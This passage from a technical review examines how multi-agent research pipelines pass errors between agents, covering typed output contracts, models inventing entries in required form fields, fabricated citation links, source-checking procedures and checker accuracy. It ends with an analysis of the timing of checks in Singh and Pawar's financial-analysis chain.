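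When Du and colleagues removed the contracts, accuracy fell by 4.5 and 4.7 points on two mathematics benchmarks, and by 4.6 and 2.6 points on two programming benchmarks. The model also designed more complicated workflows without them, adding votes and backup steps that cost more to run. The contracts helped by keeping correct answers in a usable form as they moved through the pipeline. They did not test whether an answer was correct, so a wrong answer such as "43" would also have met them.

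### 1,123 copies of an error message

An empty record can also be valid. Midway through Choudhary's work on knowledge graphs, his command-line tool reached a usage limit and printed a message about it. His software accepted any text that wasn't blank as the model's answer, so it cached the message and then returned it as the answer to 1,123 prompts.

Two builds of the graph finished without an error and produced correctly formatted summary statistics, even though they had extracted nothing from any document. Choudhary was about to use one of them to measure how much the graph varied between identical runs. The empty graph would have counted as completely different from the first one, greatly exaggerating the variation.

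A simple check stopped this by refusing to save an empty graph when there were source documents. But the check applied only to the graph as a whole. While preparing the paper, Choudhary found 13 more false answers among 4,403 saved calls. The provider's content filter had refused these requests, and the software had treated each refusal as an empty result. The rest of the graph had content, so the check never triggered.

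The same thing could happen to a research worker. If its search tool returns an error page for every query, the worker could send back an empty list of records, and a schema that permits an empty list would accept it. The contract therefore needs checks on whether a result is plausible as well as well formed:

- Record whether each tool call succeeded separately from what it returned, so that an error message can't pass as content.
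- Reject "not found" if the log shows no completed search.
- Hold back an empty report from a worker that opened many pages.
- Compare each source with similar ones. Choudhary's main graph had about nine extracted statements per abstract, so an abstract with none would have deserved a second look.

The last check would also delay some correct reports, because some pages contain nothing useful. It should send the record for review instead of deleting it.

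### Do required fields invite invented entries?

One objection to contracts is that a model may invent content to fill a required field. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested this by asking 13 models what people thought of a social media post. The models received the post and its counts of 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the replies themselves, so any description of the replies had to be invented. The models answered in prose, in a form that allowed "insufficient evidence," or in a form whose required fields had no such option. The table shows how often they invented an answer.

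| Model | Prose | Form with "insufficient evidence" | Form with required fields only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

The clearest case is GPT-5.5, which almost never invented an answer in prose but always did in the form with required fields. Telling it not to infer people's opinions made no difference in the form. Haiku's rate of invented answers was 0 percent, but it refused to fill in the form in all 40 trials and wrote an explanation instead, which a program would reject as invalid.

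Usman's conclusion that the form itself causes models to invent answers holds for GPT-5.5. But most of the open-weight models invented answers almost every time even in prose, so the form could hardly make them worse. For those models and for Sonnet, the more important result is that offering "insufficient evidence" as an answer helped little. Five open-weight models were also tested with constrained decoding that always permitted "insufficient evidence", and they never used it in the fields that described what people had supposedly written.

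The type of field also matters, because a closed list has no room for a disclaimer unless the developer includes one. In a second test, about support calls that nobody had transcribed, GPT-5.5 picked a mood for the customer from a closed list in all 20 trials. But in the text field for a quotation from the customer, it wrote that no quotation was available.

Some instructions require a model to invent entries. *SO-Bench* (2025), which tests how well models extract structured data from images, includes a prompt with rules for required fields that the model can't fill. If the schema gives no default, the model should enter the first value on a closed list, or "#" in a text field. Under the bus contract, this rule would change an unknown basis to "stated," the strongest value available.

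The contract should therefore allow a truthful entry in every field, which is why the result field includes "not found" and the basis field includes "not applicable." Retry messages should also say that "not found" is acceptable, because a message that reports only "passage missing" pushes the worker toward inventing a passage. Since many models in Usman's test ignored the option, developers also need to test their own worker on questions whose answers they have removed from the sources. If a model still invents entries, the text search can catch a made-up passage, because it won't occur on the page, but it can't catch a wrongly chosen basis.

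### Do rigid formats harm reasoning?

Another objection is that a model may reason less well when its output has to follow a format. Lee and colleagues tested ten models on mathematics, science and logic questions, with answers in free text or in one of four formats, including JSON. All six open-weight models scored lower on average with a format, by 0.9 to 6.6 points when the prompt asked for it and by 2.3 to 8.7 points when constrained decoding also enforced it. Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, scored no worse on average when only the prompt asked for a format.

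Most of the loss came from asking for a format, not from constrained decoding. In a comparison using the same prompts, asking for a format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and constrained decoding lowered them by 1.6. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) reports that constrained decoding does better than unconstrained decoding when the prompt and the output format match, but that reasoning inside JSON can be worse than reasoning in free text. Together, the two papers suggest that the loss comes mainly from making the model reason inside the required format.

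Requiring JSON can lower a model's accuracy, and this can happen even to strong models when a task is near the limit of their ability. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), a Haiku model scored 80.7 percent on one task with detailed prose instructions and 52.5 percent with JSON, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89 percent whatever the format. On competition mathematics, Claude Opus 4.7's score fell from 96.2 to 91.0 percent with JSON.

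Enforcing a schema can introduce errors that validation can't detect. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) tested small models on tool calls. In one comparison, every call was valid with or without constrained decoding, but the share with correct contents fell from 91.5 to 48.0 percent when the schema was enforced. Every incorrect call had the wrong duration in minutes, which the schema accepted because it was still a valid number.

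The remedy is to let the worker reason before it fills in the record. Lee and colleagues had models answer in free text, then convert the answer to the required format in a second call. Compared with answering directly in that format, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in 2. Letting the model think privately before writing a formatted answer helped in 43 comparisons but hurt in 11.

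Lee and colleagues warn that the second call roughly doubles the tokens used. The proportional increase would be much smaller for a research worker, because it uses most of its tokens for reading. If it reads twenty pages of 5,000 tokens each and writes 1,000 tokens of notes, converting the notes into records might add a few thousand tokens to more than 100,000.

Converting the worker's notes into a typed record is another rewrite, and it can turn "appears to have risen" into "rose" as easily as a merge can. Code should check the passage against the saved page, not the worker's notes. The notes should stay attached to the record so that a reviewer can see whether a doubt was lost in the conversion.

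## How does re-opening a cited source work, and how reliable is it?

The Arden record passed the typed contract even though its passage was only a forecast. To re-open a source, a checker (usually another language model) fetches the cited document again and judges whether it supports the claim, without relying on the worker's summary.

### The procedure

1. Split the report into single claims and list the sources for each one. A claim with no link of its own inherits the links of the earlier sentences it depends on.
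2. Fetch each source and save a dated copy. If the page won't open, try an archived copy, and if that fails too, mark the claim as unchecked.
3. Find the relevant passage. If the worker's record includes an exact passage, a text search can locate it. Otherwise, the checker searches by meaning. It also reads the surrounding text and looks for anything that limits or contradicts the claim.
4. Judge whether the source supports the claim, partly supports it, contradicts it or is silent.
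5. Accept, narrow, return or drop the claim. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for any new wording or new source, up to a set number of attempts.

The table applies the last two steps to "ridership rose 12 percent in the first year," with four different versions of the council document.

| Verdict | What the document contains | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Supports | A passenger count showing a 12 percent rise | Accept the claim |
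| Partly supports | A forecast of a 12 percent rise | Narrow it to "the council expected a 12 percent rise" |
| Contradicts | A passenger count showing a 4 percent rise | Return it to the worker with the passage |
| Silent | Routes and timetables, but no ridership figures | Return it for another source, and drop it if the worker finds none |

If the integrator has already built on the Arden claim, the three-town average and the advice to order more buses need correcting too.

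Step 1 is harder than it looks, because writers don't repeat a citation after every sentence. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, a benchmark for research reports, give a rule for recovering the missing links. Let C(*s*) be the citations attached to sentence *s*, and let R(*s*) be the earlier sentences that *s* depends on. The checker then tests *s* against

V(s) = C(s) ∪ C(s₁) ∪ C(s₂) ∪ …,

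where *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the sentences in R(*s*). In their example, a report cites a source for the efficiency of a new kind of solar cell and explains in the next sentence that the gain comes from layering materials. The explanation has no citation, so the checker tests it against the source for the efficiency figure. A wrongly inherited source does limited harm, because the checker still has to find support in it before accepting the claim.

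A language model splits the text into claims, and it misses some. In the configuration that Han and colleagues chose for large-scale use, GPT-5 mini extracted about 91 percent of the claims that human annotators had marked. An unsupported claim among the other 9 percent would not reach the later steps.

### The page before the argument

A checker needs the claim to know what to look for, but not the worker's reasons for believing it. Suppose the Arden worker adds that "the plan documents strong first-year growth." A checker that reads this first may interpret page 14 the same way. In a stricter design, the checker first reports what page 14 shows about ridership in Arden without seeing the claim, then compares its answer with the claim.

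The closest evidence on this precaution comes from people. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, recruited specialists with doctoral-level training to check claims in research reports on their own subjects. Hidden among the claims were 143 with known answers, of which 120 contained an error that the researchers had planted. Each specialist first judged the claims alone, then saw an agent's verdict and argument and decided again. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

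| Specialist alone | Agent | Claims | Specialist right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The agent's arguments corrected 32 of the specialists' mistakes and caused 4 new ones, which raised their accuracy from 60.8 to 80.4 percent. Accuracy reached 90.9 percent after two more rounds with stronger agents. The starting figure would probably have been higher for ordinary claims, since most of the test claims were deliberately wrong. A specialist who rejected every claim would have scored 84 percent.

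These results support showing a checker someone else's argument at some point. They don't show whether the checker should see it before or after reading the page, because every specialist had already reached a verdict and no comparison group saw the argument first. The arguments also came from agents that had searched for evidence, whereas a worker would be defending its own report. Reading the page first is therefore a reasonable precaution, but this experiment didn't test it. It takes little extra work, and if the checker records a verdict both before and after seeing the argument, a reviewer can find the cases where the argument changed the verdict.

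The last row of the table is a warning about agreement. When the specialist and the agent were both wrong, the specialist never recovered.

### A 17-fold figure credited to the wrong paper

*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes software that checks an agent's planned actions before they reach a company's servers. Its review of earlier work contains a citation error that makes a good test of re-opening a cited source.

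They cite Cemri and colleagues for the MAST failure taxonomy. In the next sentence, they credit the same team with finding that uncoordinated multi-agent systems can amplify errors by up to 17 times, while centralized systems with "validation bottlenecks" limit this to about 4.4 times. Neither result is in the main text of the MAST paper. Both are in the introduction to the scaling study by Kim and colleagues, who present 17.2 and 4.4 as their own findings, use the same phrase about bottlenecks, and cite MAST for its 14 failure modes.

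Several simpler checks would miss the error. The sentence with the two figures has no reference number and begins with "Their findings," so a checker that tested only sentences with citation markers would skip it. Under the inheritance rule, the sentence takes the MAST reference from the one before it. That reference leads to a real paper on the right subject, so it would pass a test for broken links.

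Next, the checker has to find the passage. A search of the MAST paper for "17 times" finds a match, but it is in a math problem about mowing lawns, reproduced in an appendix. A checker that looked only for the number could accept the citation because of this match, while one that read the surrounding text would reject it and keep looking. One good passage can be enough to show that a source supports a claim, but a checker has to search the whole source, including tables and appendices, before concluding that it contains no support.

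The verdict is "silent," so the claim goes back for another source. The right paper is easy to find because He and Yu cite the scaling study in their next paragraph. With the reference corrected, the checker runs again and finds both figures. However, the source only partly supports the wording, because the two factors measure extra computational work, not the number of wrong claims. To detect this, the checker would need the definition from later in the scaling study, since the introduction describes the 17.2 as individual mistakes cascading to the final output.

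A narrower sentence might read, "Kim and colleagues estimated trace-level amplification factors of 17.2 for independent systems and 4.4 for centralized ones." He and Yu also refer to "the error amplification documented by Cemri et al." in their next paragraph, and that sentence would need the same correction.

Re-opening a source can raise a false alarm if the source has changed since it was cited. He and Yu describe the scaling study as covering 180 configurations, with a gain of up to 80.9 percent on tasks that divide into parallel parts. The current text gives 260 configurations and 80.8 percent. A checker that compared the two would report a contradiction, although He and Yu may have read an earlier version. Their reference gives a year but no version number. A dated copy of the page they used would show whether their figures matched it.

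In the other example, the result of the check depends on which part of the source the checker reads. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites MAST for a split of failures into three categories of 41.77, 36.94 and 21.30 percent. One figure in the MAST paper gives 44.2, 32.3 and 23.5 percent for the same categories, based on 1,642 traces (records of runs). Another gives the quoted percentages, based on 210 traces. *Silent Failure* mentions "200+ traces," so the quotation is correct, but a checker that read only the figure for 1,642 traces would have marked it as wrong.

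### Links to pages that may never have existed

The most basic citation failure is a link that doesn't open. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested about 23,000 links from ten systems that had answered the same research questions. When a link returned an error or didn't connect, they looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They counted a dead link as stale if it had an archived copy and as fabricated if it didn't.

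Depending on the system, 5 to 18 percent of the links were dead, and 3 to 13 percent were fabricated by this definition. The fabrication rate was 10.7 percent for systems that carried out long research tasks and 4.8 percent for models with a simple search tool. Most of this gap comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep-research mode, which supplied almost three-quarters of the links in the first group and had a fabrication rate of 13.3 percent. The rate for OpenAI's equivalent was 3.5 percent, lower than for most of the models with a simple search tool.

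Rao and colleagues suggest that a model may blend addresses it has retrieved into a plausible new one. They also suggest that OpenAI's system may have limited its links to pages it had visited, though they couldn't inspect either product. The typed contract would impose the same limit by checking addresses against the worker's log.

The archive misses many real pages, so a page with no archived copy may still have existed. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that these gaps inflate the fabricated share, but they call their rates lower bounds, partly because they excluded pages that refused automated visitors. It is safer to treat 3 to 13 percent as an estimate that could be too high or too low. The tested systems date from 2025 or earlier.

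Testing links and replacing dead ones worked well for capable models. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small tool that tests links and let them replace any that failed. On 435 questions, the share of dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These final figures may be slightly too low, because the paper separately reports that 1.8 percent of GPT-5.1's final links were probably fabricated. If fabricated links are a subset of dead links, their share can't exceed the 0.6 percent reported as dead.

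A weaker model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept proposing links that had already been flagged. After up to 14 rounds of correction, 48 fabricated links remained. The orchestrators that detected a loop and then repeated it behaved similarly. The software around the model should therefore remove dead links itself rather than leave that decision to the model.

A working link can still point to the wrong source. A model told that a link is dead could replace it with any working page on the same subject, and the new link would pass the tool's check. The experiment tested whether pages existed, not whether they supported the claims.

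### Live links with weak support

It is harder to say how often a working citation fails to support its sentence, because researchers count different things. For example, the 64.5 percent that Hirsch and colleagues found for AI-Q is a share of claims.

Han and colleagues scored a wider range of systems. Their "information integrity" score, out of 10, combines several measures, including whether claims are factual and whether the cited pages support them. Among the five deep-research systems they tested, it ranged from 5.90 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 6.97 for OpenAI's. Because the score is a composite, it can't be read as the percentage of citations that were sound.

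More research steps didn't reliably improve scores. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 6.92 with ordinary web search and 5.96 as a deep-research system, while Qwen3 rose from 5.10 to 6.44. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, so the scores are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how a current system would perform.

In the DeepFact test set, 27 percent of the claims without a planted error were unsupported. Huang and colleagues deliberately chose important and risky claims, so this figure doesn't estimate the ordinary failure rate. They also judged each claim against the wider scientific literature, so a claim could match its cited page and still count as unsupported.

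### How accurate are the checkers?

Huang and colleagues compared several automatic checkers on 621 claims from 15 reports, including the 143 with known answers. Most older checkers split text into small facts and compare each one with short search excerpts. Their checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant documents and then asks detailed questions about each one.

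The paper gives accuracy, along with the share *R* of sound claims that each checker accepted. From these, the catch rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f* follow. If *A* is the accuracy and *s* is the share of claims that are sound, then

f = 1 − R and d = (A − sR) / (1 − s).

The published scores imply that *s* is about 0.61. The resulting catch rates could be off by a few points.

| Checker | Model | Accuracy | *d* | *f* |
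|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | GPT-4.1 | 55.9% | 80% | 59% |
| FIRE | GPT-4.1 | 58.5% | 59% | 42% |
| GPT-Researcher | GPT-4.1 | 69.1% | 22% | 1% |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 76% | 12% |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-5 | 87.2% | 80% | 8% |

SAFE and the best version of DeepFact-Eval catch about the same share of unsupported claims, but SAFE also rejects more than half of the sound ones. Huang and colleagues explain that the evidence for a research claim is rarely in one sentence, so a checker that reads only excerpts often finds no support and rejects the claim. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent that they adapted for checking, tends instead to accept a document on the right topic as support, which is how the MAST citation could have passed.

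In a report where 10 of 100 claims are unsupported, the GPT-5 version would flag 8 of those 10 and about 7 of the 90 supported claims. Dropping every flagged claim would remove nearly as many supported claims as unsupported ones, so returning flagged claims to the worker is usually better.

The DeepFact-Eval scores may be somewhat too high, because two versions of the checker supplied arguments while specialists revised the answer key. The specialists accepted only arguments they found stronger, but the key could still have moved toward the checker's way of judging. However, the final key was right on only 90.9 percent of the claims with known answers, so some of the checker's disagreements with it are probably not mistakes by the checker.

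DeepFact-Eval's results on an outside test are somewhat reassuring. It agreed with 84.6 percent of the labels in SciFact, an existing collection of scientific claims. Huang and colleagues then examined the disagreements and raised its estimated accuracy to 94.7 percent, because many of the labels looked wrong or ambiguous. But examining only disagreements can raise the estimate and not lower it, because it misses cases where the checker and the label are wrong in the same way.

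DeepFact-Eval also has a broader scope than source re-opening, because it searches for any good evidence on a claim, while step 4 of the procedure checks the cited page. DEER's checker is closer to step 4 because it opens the sources that the report cites. Its final configuration reached an F1 score of 87.25 against expert labels. F1 combines the share of the checker's positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives it finds, so it doesn't give *d* or *f* separately. Han and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.73 with human experts, but this is for ratings of report quality, not claim checking.

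Their comparison of settings has a practical lesson about how much of a page to read:

| Claims checked together | Text given to the checker | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full source | 87.25 |
| 10 | Full source | 90.91 |
| 10 | Relevant excerpts only | 83.10 |
| 20 | Full source | 91.61 |
| 20 | Relevant excerpts only | 87.25 |

Excerpts lowered the score by 4 to 8 points, which fits the MAST example, where a keyword search would have missed the deciding text. Checking several claims together helped when they all cited the same page, but in DeepFact, accuracy fell from 83.4 to 76.3 percent when the checker handled ten related claims at once. Those claims shared a topic but not necessarily a source, which may explain the difference.

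### Matching figures to tool results

Ordinary code can check some numbers without a language model. If the software saves every result that a worker's tools return, it can search those results for each figure in the report. A figure with no match needs a formula, such as Corley's 2,220,000 / 2,000,000 − 1, so that the code can trace the inputs instead. Figures that the code still can't trace go back to the worker.

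He and Yu include a related test in their system for cloud computing. Before an agent acts, the software compares the agent's stated reason with live measurements. If the agent requests to shut down a machine because of high processor use, but the readings show a load of 15 percent, the software blocks the shutdown. In a simulation with 2,500 unsafe requests, fixed rules stopped 2,325, and this comparison stopped the other 175.

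A perfect result on 175 simulated cases is weak evidence that the method would work on research reports. The contradictions in He and Yu's examples are obvious, such as an emergency shutdown for overheating when the temperature is normal. The system also compares each reason with only one current reading, while a research worker may have seen hundreds of numbers on dozens of pages.

With that many numbers, accidental matches become likely. A match is stronger evidence if the code also compares the unit, place and period, which would rule out the lawn-mowing problem. These comparisons still wouldn't catch the Arden error, because "12 percent," "ridership," "Arden" and "first year" all appear in the forecast.

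### Closed pages, changed pages and missing evidence

A checker often can't open a page that a person could. In one of Rao and colleagues' two question sets, between 6.6 and 17.0 percent of the links, depending on the model, led to sites that refused the automated request. Most were academic publishers. When the team tried such pages with a real browser, 99.7 percent were live. A checker that treated every failed request as a missing source would therefore reject many good citations, especially for research papers. Step 2 therefore marks these claims as unchecked, and the integrator can keep them if it carries the label through to the final answer.

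If a page has changed since the worker read it, the checker can open the source successfully but see different content. Saving a copy when the worker reads the page avoids this. It may still be worth checking the current page, in case the publisher has corrected the cited figure.

When a claim combines several sources, a checker has to consider their evidence together. If it tests one page at a time, it won't find the 9 percent average on any of them. It has to split the claim into the three figures and the calculation, or read all three pages together. The same applies to comparisons ("Arden's rise was three times Brill's") and claims about a trend across many studies. When a sentence has four links, the links alone don't show whether it needs all four or only one.

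A source can also support a claim and still be wrong, like the count from faulty equipment. Huang and colleagues object that citation checks confuse support from a text with support from the scientific consensus, since the text may be outdated, disputed or selectively chosen. Detecting such errors requires searching for other evidence, as DeepFact-Eval does, and judging which source deserves more trust.

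The same limit applies to omissions. A checker that reads the whole page can notice that the worker left out the exclusion of school buses. To notice that the worker never looked for towns where free travel failed, it would need the worker's search log or a search of its own, because the cited pages are unlikely to mention that gap.

Uncited claims are the easiest to skip by accident. DEER's inheritance rule recovers a source for some of them, but others have none. The report in the solar example also claims that the panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane, which no earlier sentence supports. DEER classifies this claim as having no source and excludes it from verification, which tests only claims that have evidence to compare against. A pipeline that copied this classification should send such claims back to the worker, because a confident statement with no source is more likely to be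 invented than one with a link.

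## At which handoff should sources be re-checked?

A pipeline can re-open the council document when the Arden worker returns its report, after the integrator has written the answer, or at both points. The first check is a boundary gate, which can pass, correct, return or block a claim at a handoff before the next model uses it. The second is an end check, which examines only the finished output. A gate on the Arden report needs to test only one sentence and one link. By the time of an end check, the 12 percent may appear only as part of a 9 percent average, but this check can also find errors that the integrator introduced.

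Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, compared gates with a check at the end and concluded that when a check happens matters more than whether there is one, but their experiment supports a narrower conclusion.

### A cost figure passed down a chain

Singh and Pawar built a chain of four agents. A Researcher extracts figures from a company's official filings, an Analyst calculates changes and ratios, a Writer writes up the analysis in 300 to 500 words, and a Reviewer checks that the text is consistent. Each agent receives only the previous agent's text.

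The questions came from FinanceBench, a public set of 150 expert-answered questions about company filings. Singh and Pawar dropped the ten that had no numbers to alter, leaving 140. After the Researcher finished, a script changed two or three numbers per question, 346 in all. It moved dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15 to 40 percent, and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

Their example uses Boeing's cost of goods sold, which the Researcher reports as $71.2 billion instead of the correct $63.1 billion. The Analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3 percent increase, the Writer attributes the increase to supply chain disruptions, and the Reviewer approves the analysis. Like the three-town average, the 8.3 percent figure does not appear anywhere in the source.

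In the first experiment, two checkers examined every agent's output. One was GPT-4o, which had to flag suspicious claims without seeing the filings or the right answers. The other was a script that compared numbers with the benchmark's answers and evidence, and with the Researcher's text before the changes.

| Output checked | GPT-4o without sources | Number matcher with references | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
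| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The 72.0 percent figure is the closest thing to a catch rate, *d*, for a supervisor that reads a report without its sources. It applies only to planted numerical errors, and GPT-4o's only task was to look for them. Singh and Pawar give no false-alarm rate, so GPT-4o may also have flagged many correct figures.

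The catch rate on the Researcher's text varied widely by model, from 51.4 percent for Llama-3-70B to 87.0 percent for Qwen3.5-397B. All the models caught altered percentages fairly easily, because a large shift often looks absurd. Most had more trouble with altered dollar amounts, since a large company's costs could plausibly be 15 percent higher. A checker without sources can judge only plausibility, so it would probably miss smaller errors more often. Even the Boeing figure, which is 12.8 percent too high, is closer to the truth than the altered dollar amounts in the test.

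Singh and Pawar read the fall from 72.0 to 50.9 percent as evidence that rewriting hides errors. Some of the fall may simply be due to wrong numbers dropping out of the text. In a later experiment with a different model, only 60.7 percent of the wrong numbers reached the final report when there were no checks. Most of the others disappeared when the Writer condensed the analysis.

If the first chain lost numbers at the same rate, GPT-4o flagged about 74 percent of the wrong numbers present in the Researcher's text and 84 percent of those present in the Reviewer's, so the remaining errors would have been no harder to spot. This calculation combines two chains, so it shows only that the explanation is possible. Some of the 82 errors (23.7 percent) that neither checker flagged in the final text may also have no longer been there, although Singh and Pawar count them as undetected survivors.

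### Gates against an end check

The main experiment ran the whole chain on Gemini 2.5 Flash in three versions. The first had no check. The second applied a number matcher after the Reviewer finished. The third applied the same matcher at each of the three handoffs and attached a correction to every flagged figure before the next agent read the text.

| Result | No check | End check | Boundary gates |
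|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Correction rate | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Quality score, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The gates flagged 266 of the 346 errors. In 87 of those cases, the wrong figure disappeared but the next agents didn't carry the correct one forward, which left a gap in the analysis. Singh and Pawar blame these gaps for most of the drop in quality from 4.44 to 3.93. They suggest giving the next agent the correct value instead of a note about it. The quality score measured internal consistency without checking facts, so a fluent report built on a false figure could score higher than an accurate report with a gap.

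It is hard to tell how much the gates lowered quality. The version with gates scored 0.23 points lower than the version with no check, but the version with an end check scored 0.28 points higher, even though that check ran after the report was finished and couldn't change it. The 0.28-point difference must come from variation between runs or in the scoring, and it is larger than the drop measured for the gates. Because the end check couldn't change the report, the 2.3-point difference in surviving errors between no check and the end check isn't a benefit of end checking either.

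The correction rate also overstates the effect of the gates. It was 26.6 percent with no check at all, so some correct values would have reached the final report without them.

### Timing and the power to correct

The end check failed because nothing happened after it flagged an error. The gates ran earlier and could also correct the errors they found, so the experiment can't show whether the timing or the correction mattered.

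Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested one of the missing combinations. They planted a false claim in several multi-agent systems and added a layer that intercepted every message, split it into claims and labeled each claim as confirmed, contradicted or uncertain. The layer blocked contradicted claims and returned them to the sender with the conflicting evidence. In its strictest setting, it kept the false claim out of the final result in 94 percent of runs on average. In a separate test, the layer without blocking and returning kept the false claim out in 3.1 percent of runs, compared with 2.2 percent with no layer.

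| When the check runs | It can only flag | It can correct, return or block |
|---|---|---|
| At handoffs | False claim kept out in 3.1% of runs, against 2.2% with no check (Xie and colleagues) | False claim kept out in 94% of runs (Xie and colleagues); 16.2% of errors left, against 60.7% with no check (Singh and Pawar) |
| At the end | 58.4% of errors left, against 60.7% with no check (Singh and Pawar) | Neither study tested this |

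Flagging errors early helped about as little as flagging them late. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), a theoretical paper, similarly concludes that a central agent helps only to the extent that it can both see and suppress inconsistencies between workers. It remains an open question whether an early check still beats a late one when both can correct errors.

A source check at the end of the pipeline can change the report's claims. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes an agent that takes a finished report, identifies the claims its conclusions depend on, and retrieves independent evidence for each. The agent keeps supported claims, corrects contradicted ones, and qualifies or removes the rest.

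A rough calculation suggests that an end check could have done slightly better than the gates in the financial chain. The first gate flagged 75.4 percent of the wrong numbers when 96.8 percent were in the text, so it caught about 78 percent of those present. If an end check had flagged the same share of the 60.7 percent that reached the final report, and a writer had removed each one, about 13 percent would have remained, compared with 16.2 percent with the gates.

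The assumption is generous, since the matcher may miss more numbers after a rewrite. Deleting the $71.2 billion would also leave the 8.3 percent increase in place. But the gates' result may have the same problem, because the survival figures seem to include only the wrong numbers and not anything agents calculated from them.

Early checks may also work better for other reasons, although the evidence is thin. Xie and colleagues found that a system had produced 1.0 rounds of contaminated text when they intervened at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. This measure includes contaminated text written before the intervention, so it almost has to grow with delay. It doesn't show that late corrections fail more often, although Xie and colleagues present it as growing resistance to correction. But the repair does get larger as more of the text comes to depend on the claim.

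According to *ReasoningFlow* (2026), checks that a single model makes in the middle of its reasoning often correct errors, while most checks after its first answer restate that answer. The parallel with pipelines is loose, because an end check that re-opens sources has new evidence that a model rereading its own answer lacks.

The benefit of an early check probably depends on what information each handoff loses. Singh and Pawar's agents passed on only text, while the chains in which Jamshidi and colleagues saw hallucination scores fall also passed on the prompt and every earlier answer. Singh and Pawar acknowledge that they didn't test typed fields or attached citations, which might prevent some of the damage. If the integrator keeps the source passage for every claim and the formula for every average, an end check can trace the 9 percent back to page 14. I therefore expect a typed contract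 to narrow the gap between early and late checks, but no experiment has tested this.

### Why the escape rates don't multiply

Singh and Pawar also propose a formula for predicting how many errors survive in a chain of any length. They define the escape rate *s*ₖ as the share of errors that gate *k* doesn't flag, and multiply the rates:

s₁ × s₂ × s₃ = 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106.

The multiplication predicts 10.6 percent, but the measured figure was 16.2 percent. The paper attributes the gap to numbers that the matcher missed because they had been rounded or reformatted. But the multiplication is wrong because it assumes that each gate is as likely to catch an error the previous gate missed as any other error.

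The first gate alone caught 75.4 percent of the errors, and all three gates together caught 76.9 percent. The first gate missed 85 errors, and the other two caught 5 of those. The second gate flagged 179 errors, but the first had already flagged at least 174 of them. If the first two gates had missed errors independently, they would together have caught about 88 percent (1 − 0.246 × 0.483).

This is expected of three copies of the same matcher with the same references. If the matcher can't match a number because of the way an agent wrote it, it will probably fail again at the next handoff. *Maat* (2026), which describes a system for checking handoffs against business rules, gives a related warning that multiplying the success rates of successive agents is useful only as intuition, because later agents reuse earlier agents' output and their failures aren't independent.

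The escape rates are also misleading because each is a share of all 346 errors, including those no longer in the text when the gate ran. The last column below corrects for this, assuming the gates flagged only wrong numbers that were still present.

| Gate | Wrong numbers still present | Flagged, of all 346 | Flagged, of those present |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the Researcher | 96.8% | 75.4% | 78% |
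| After the Analyst | 70.2% | 51.7% | 74% |
| After the Writer | 24.6% | 10.7% | 43% |

Singh and Pawar interpret the third gate's escape rate of 89.3 percent as showing that nearly nine in ten errors are unrecoverable by then, and that this explains why the end check failed. But most of those "escaped" errors were already gone from the text. The corrected rate falls at the third gate, but the errors that got that far probably included many that the matcher could never detect. In the first experiment, where no gate had removed the easy cases, the matcher still flagged 67.1 percent of all errors in the Reviewer's output.

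Based on the same rates, Singh and Pawar advise developers to add a gate at the first handoff before any other. They rate it as more valuable than the other two combined, but they never ran the chain with only one gate. After the first gate, 70.2 percent of the wrong numbers were still in the Analyst's output, compared with 92.2 percent in the chain without gates. The difference was larger after the second gate, with 24.6 percent remaining in the Writer's output, compared with 65.9 percent without gates. The second gate found few new errors, but repeating the corrections may have made the Writer more likely to act on them.

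The design also favors the first gate because the script planted every error just before it. In a real pipeline, the Analyst can miscalculate or the Writer can drop a qualification, and the first gate runs too early to catch either mistake.

The experiment also makes the gates look better than they would in deployment, because it gave them the benchmark's reference values. A real pipeline has to get its reference by re-opening the source, and even the best checker in the DeepFact comparison wrongly flagged some sound claims. Singh and Pawar report that only 1 of the 266 interventions was mistaken. This is the share of flags that were wrong, not the share of sound claims that were flagged, but few source checkers would come close to it.

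Second, a script created the errors by changing numbers, and a number matcher would miss an error like Arden's at every gate.

The chains also ran on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were far from the strongest models of 2026. A newer model might carry corrections forward more reliably. It might also detect more errors without any gate, leaving fewer for the gates to catch.

### Predicting how far an error travels

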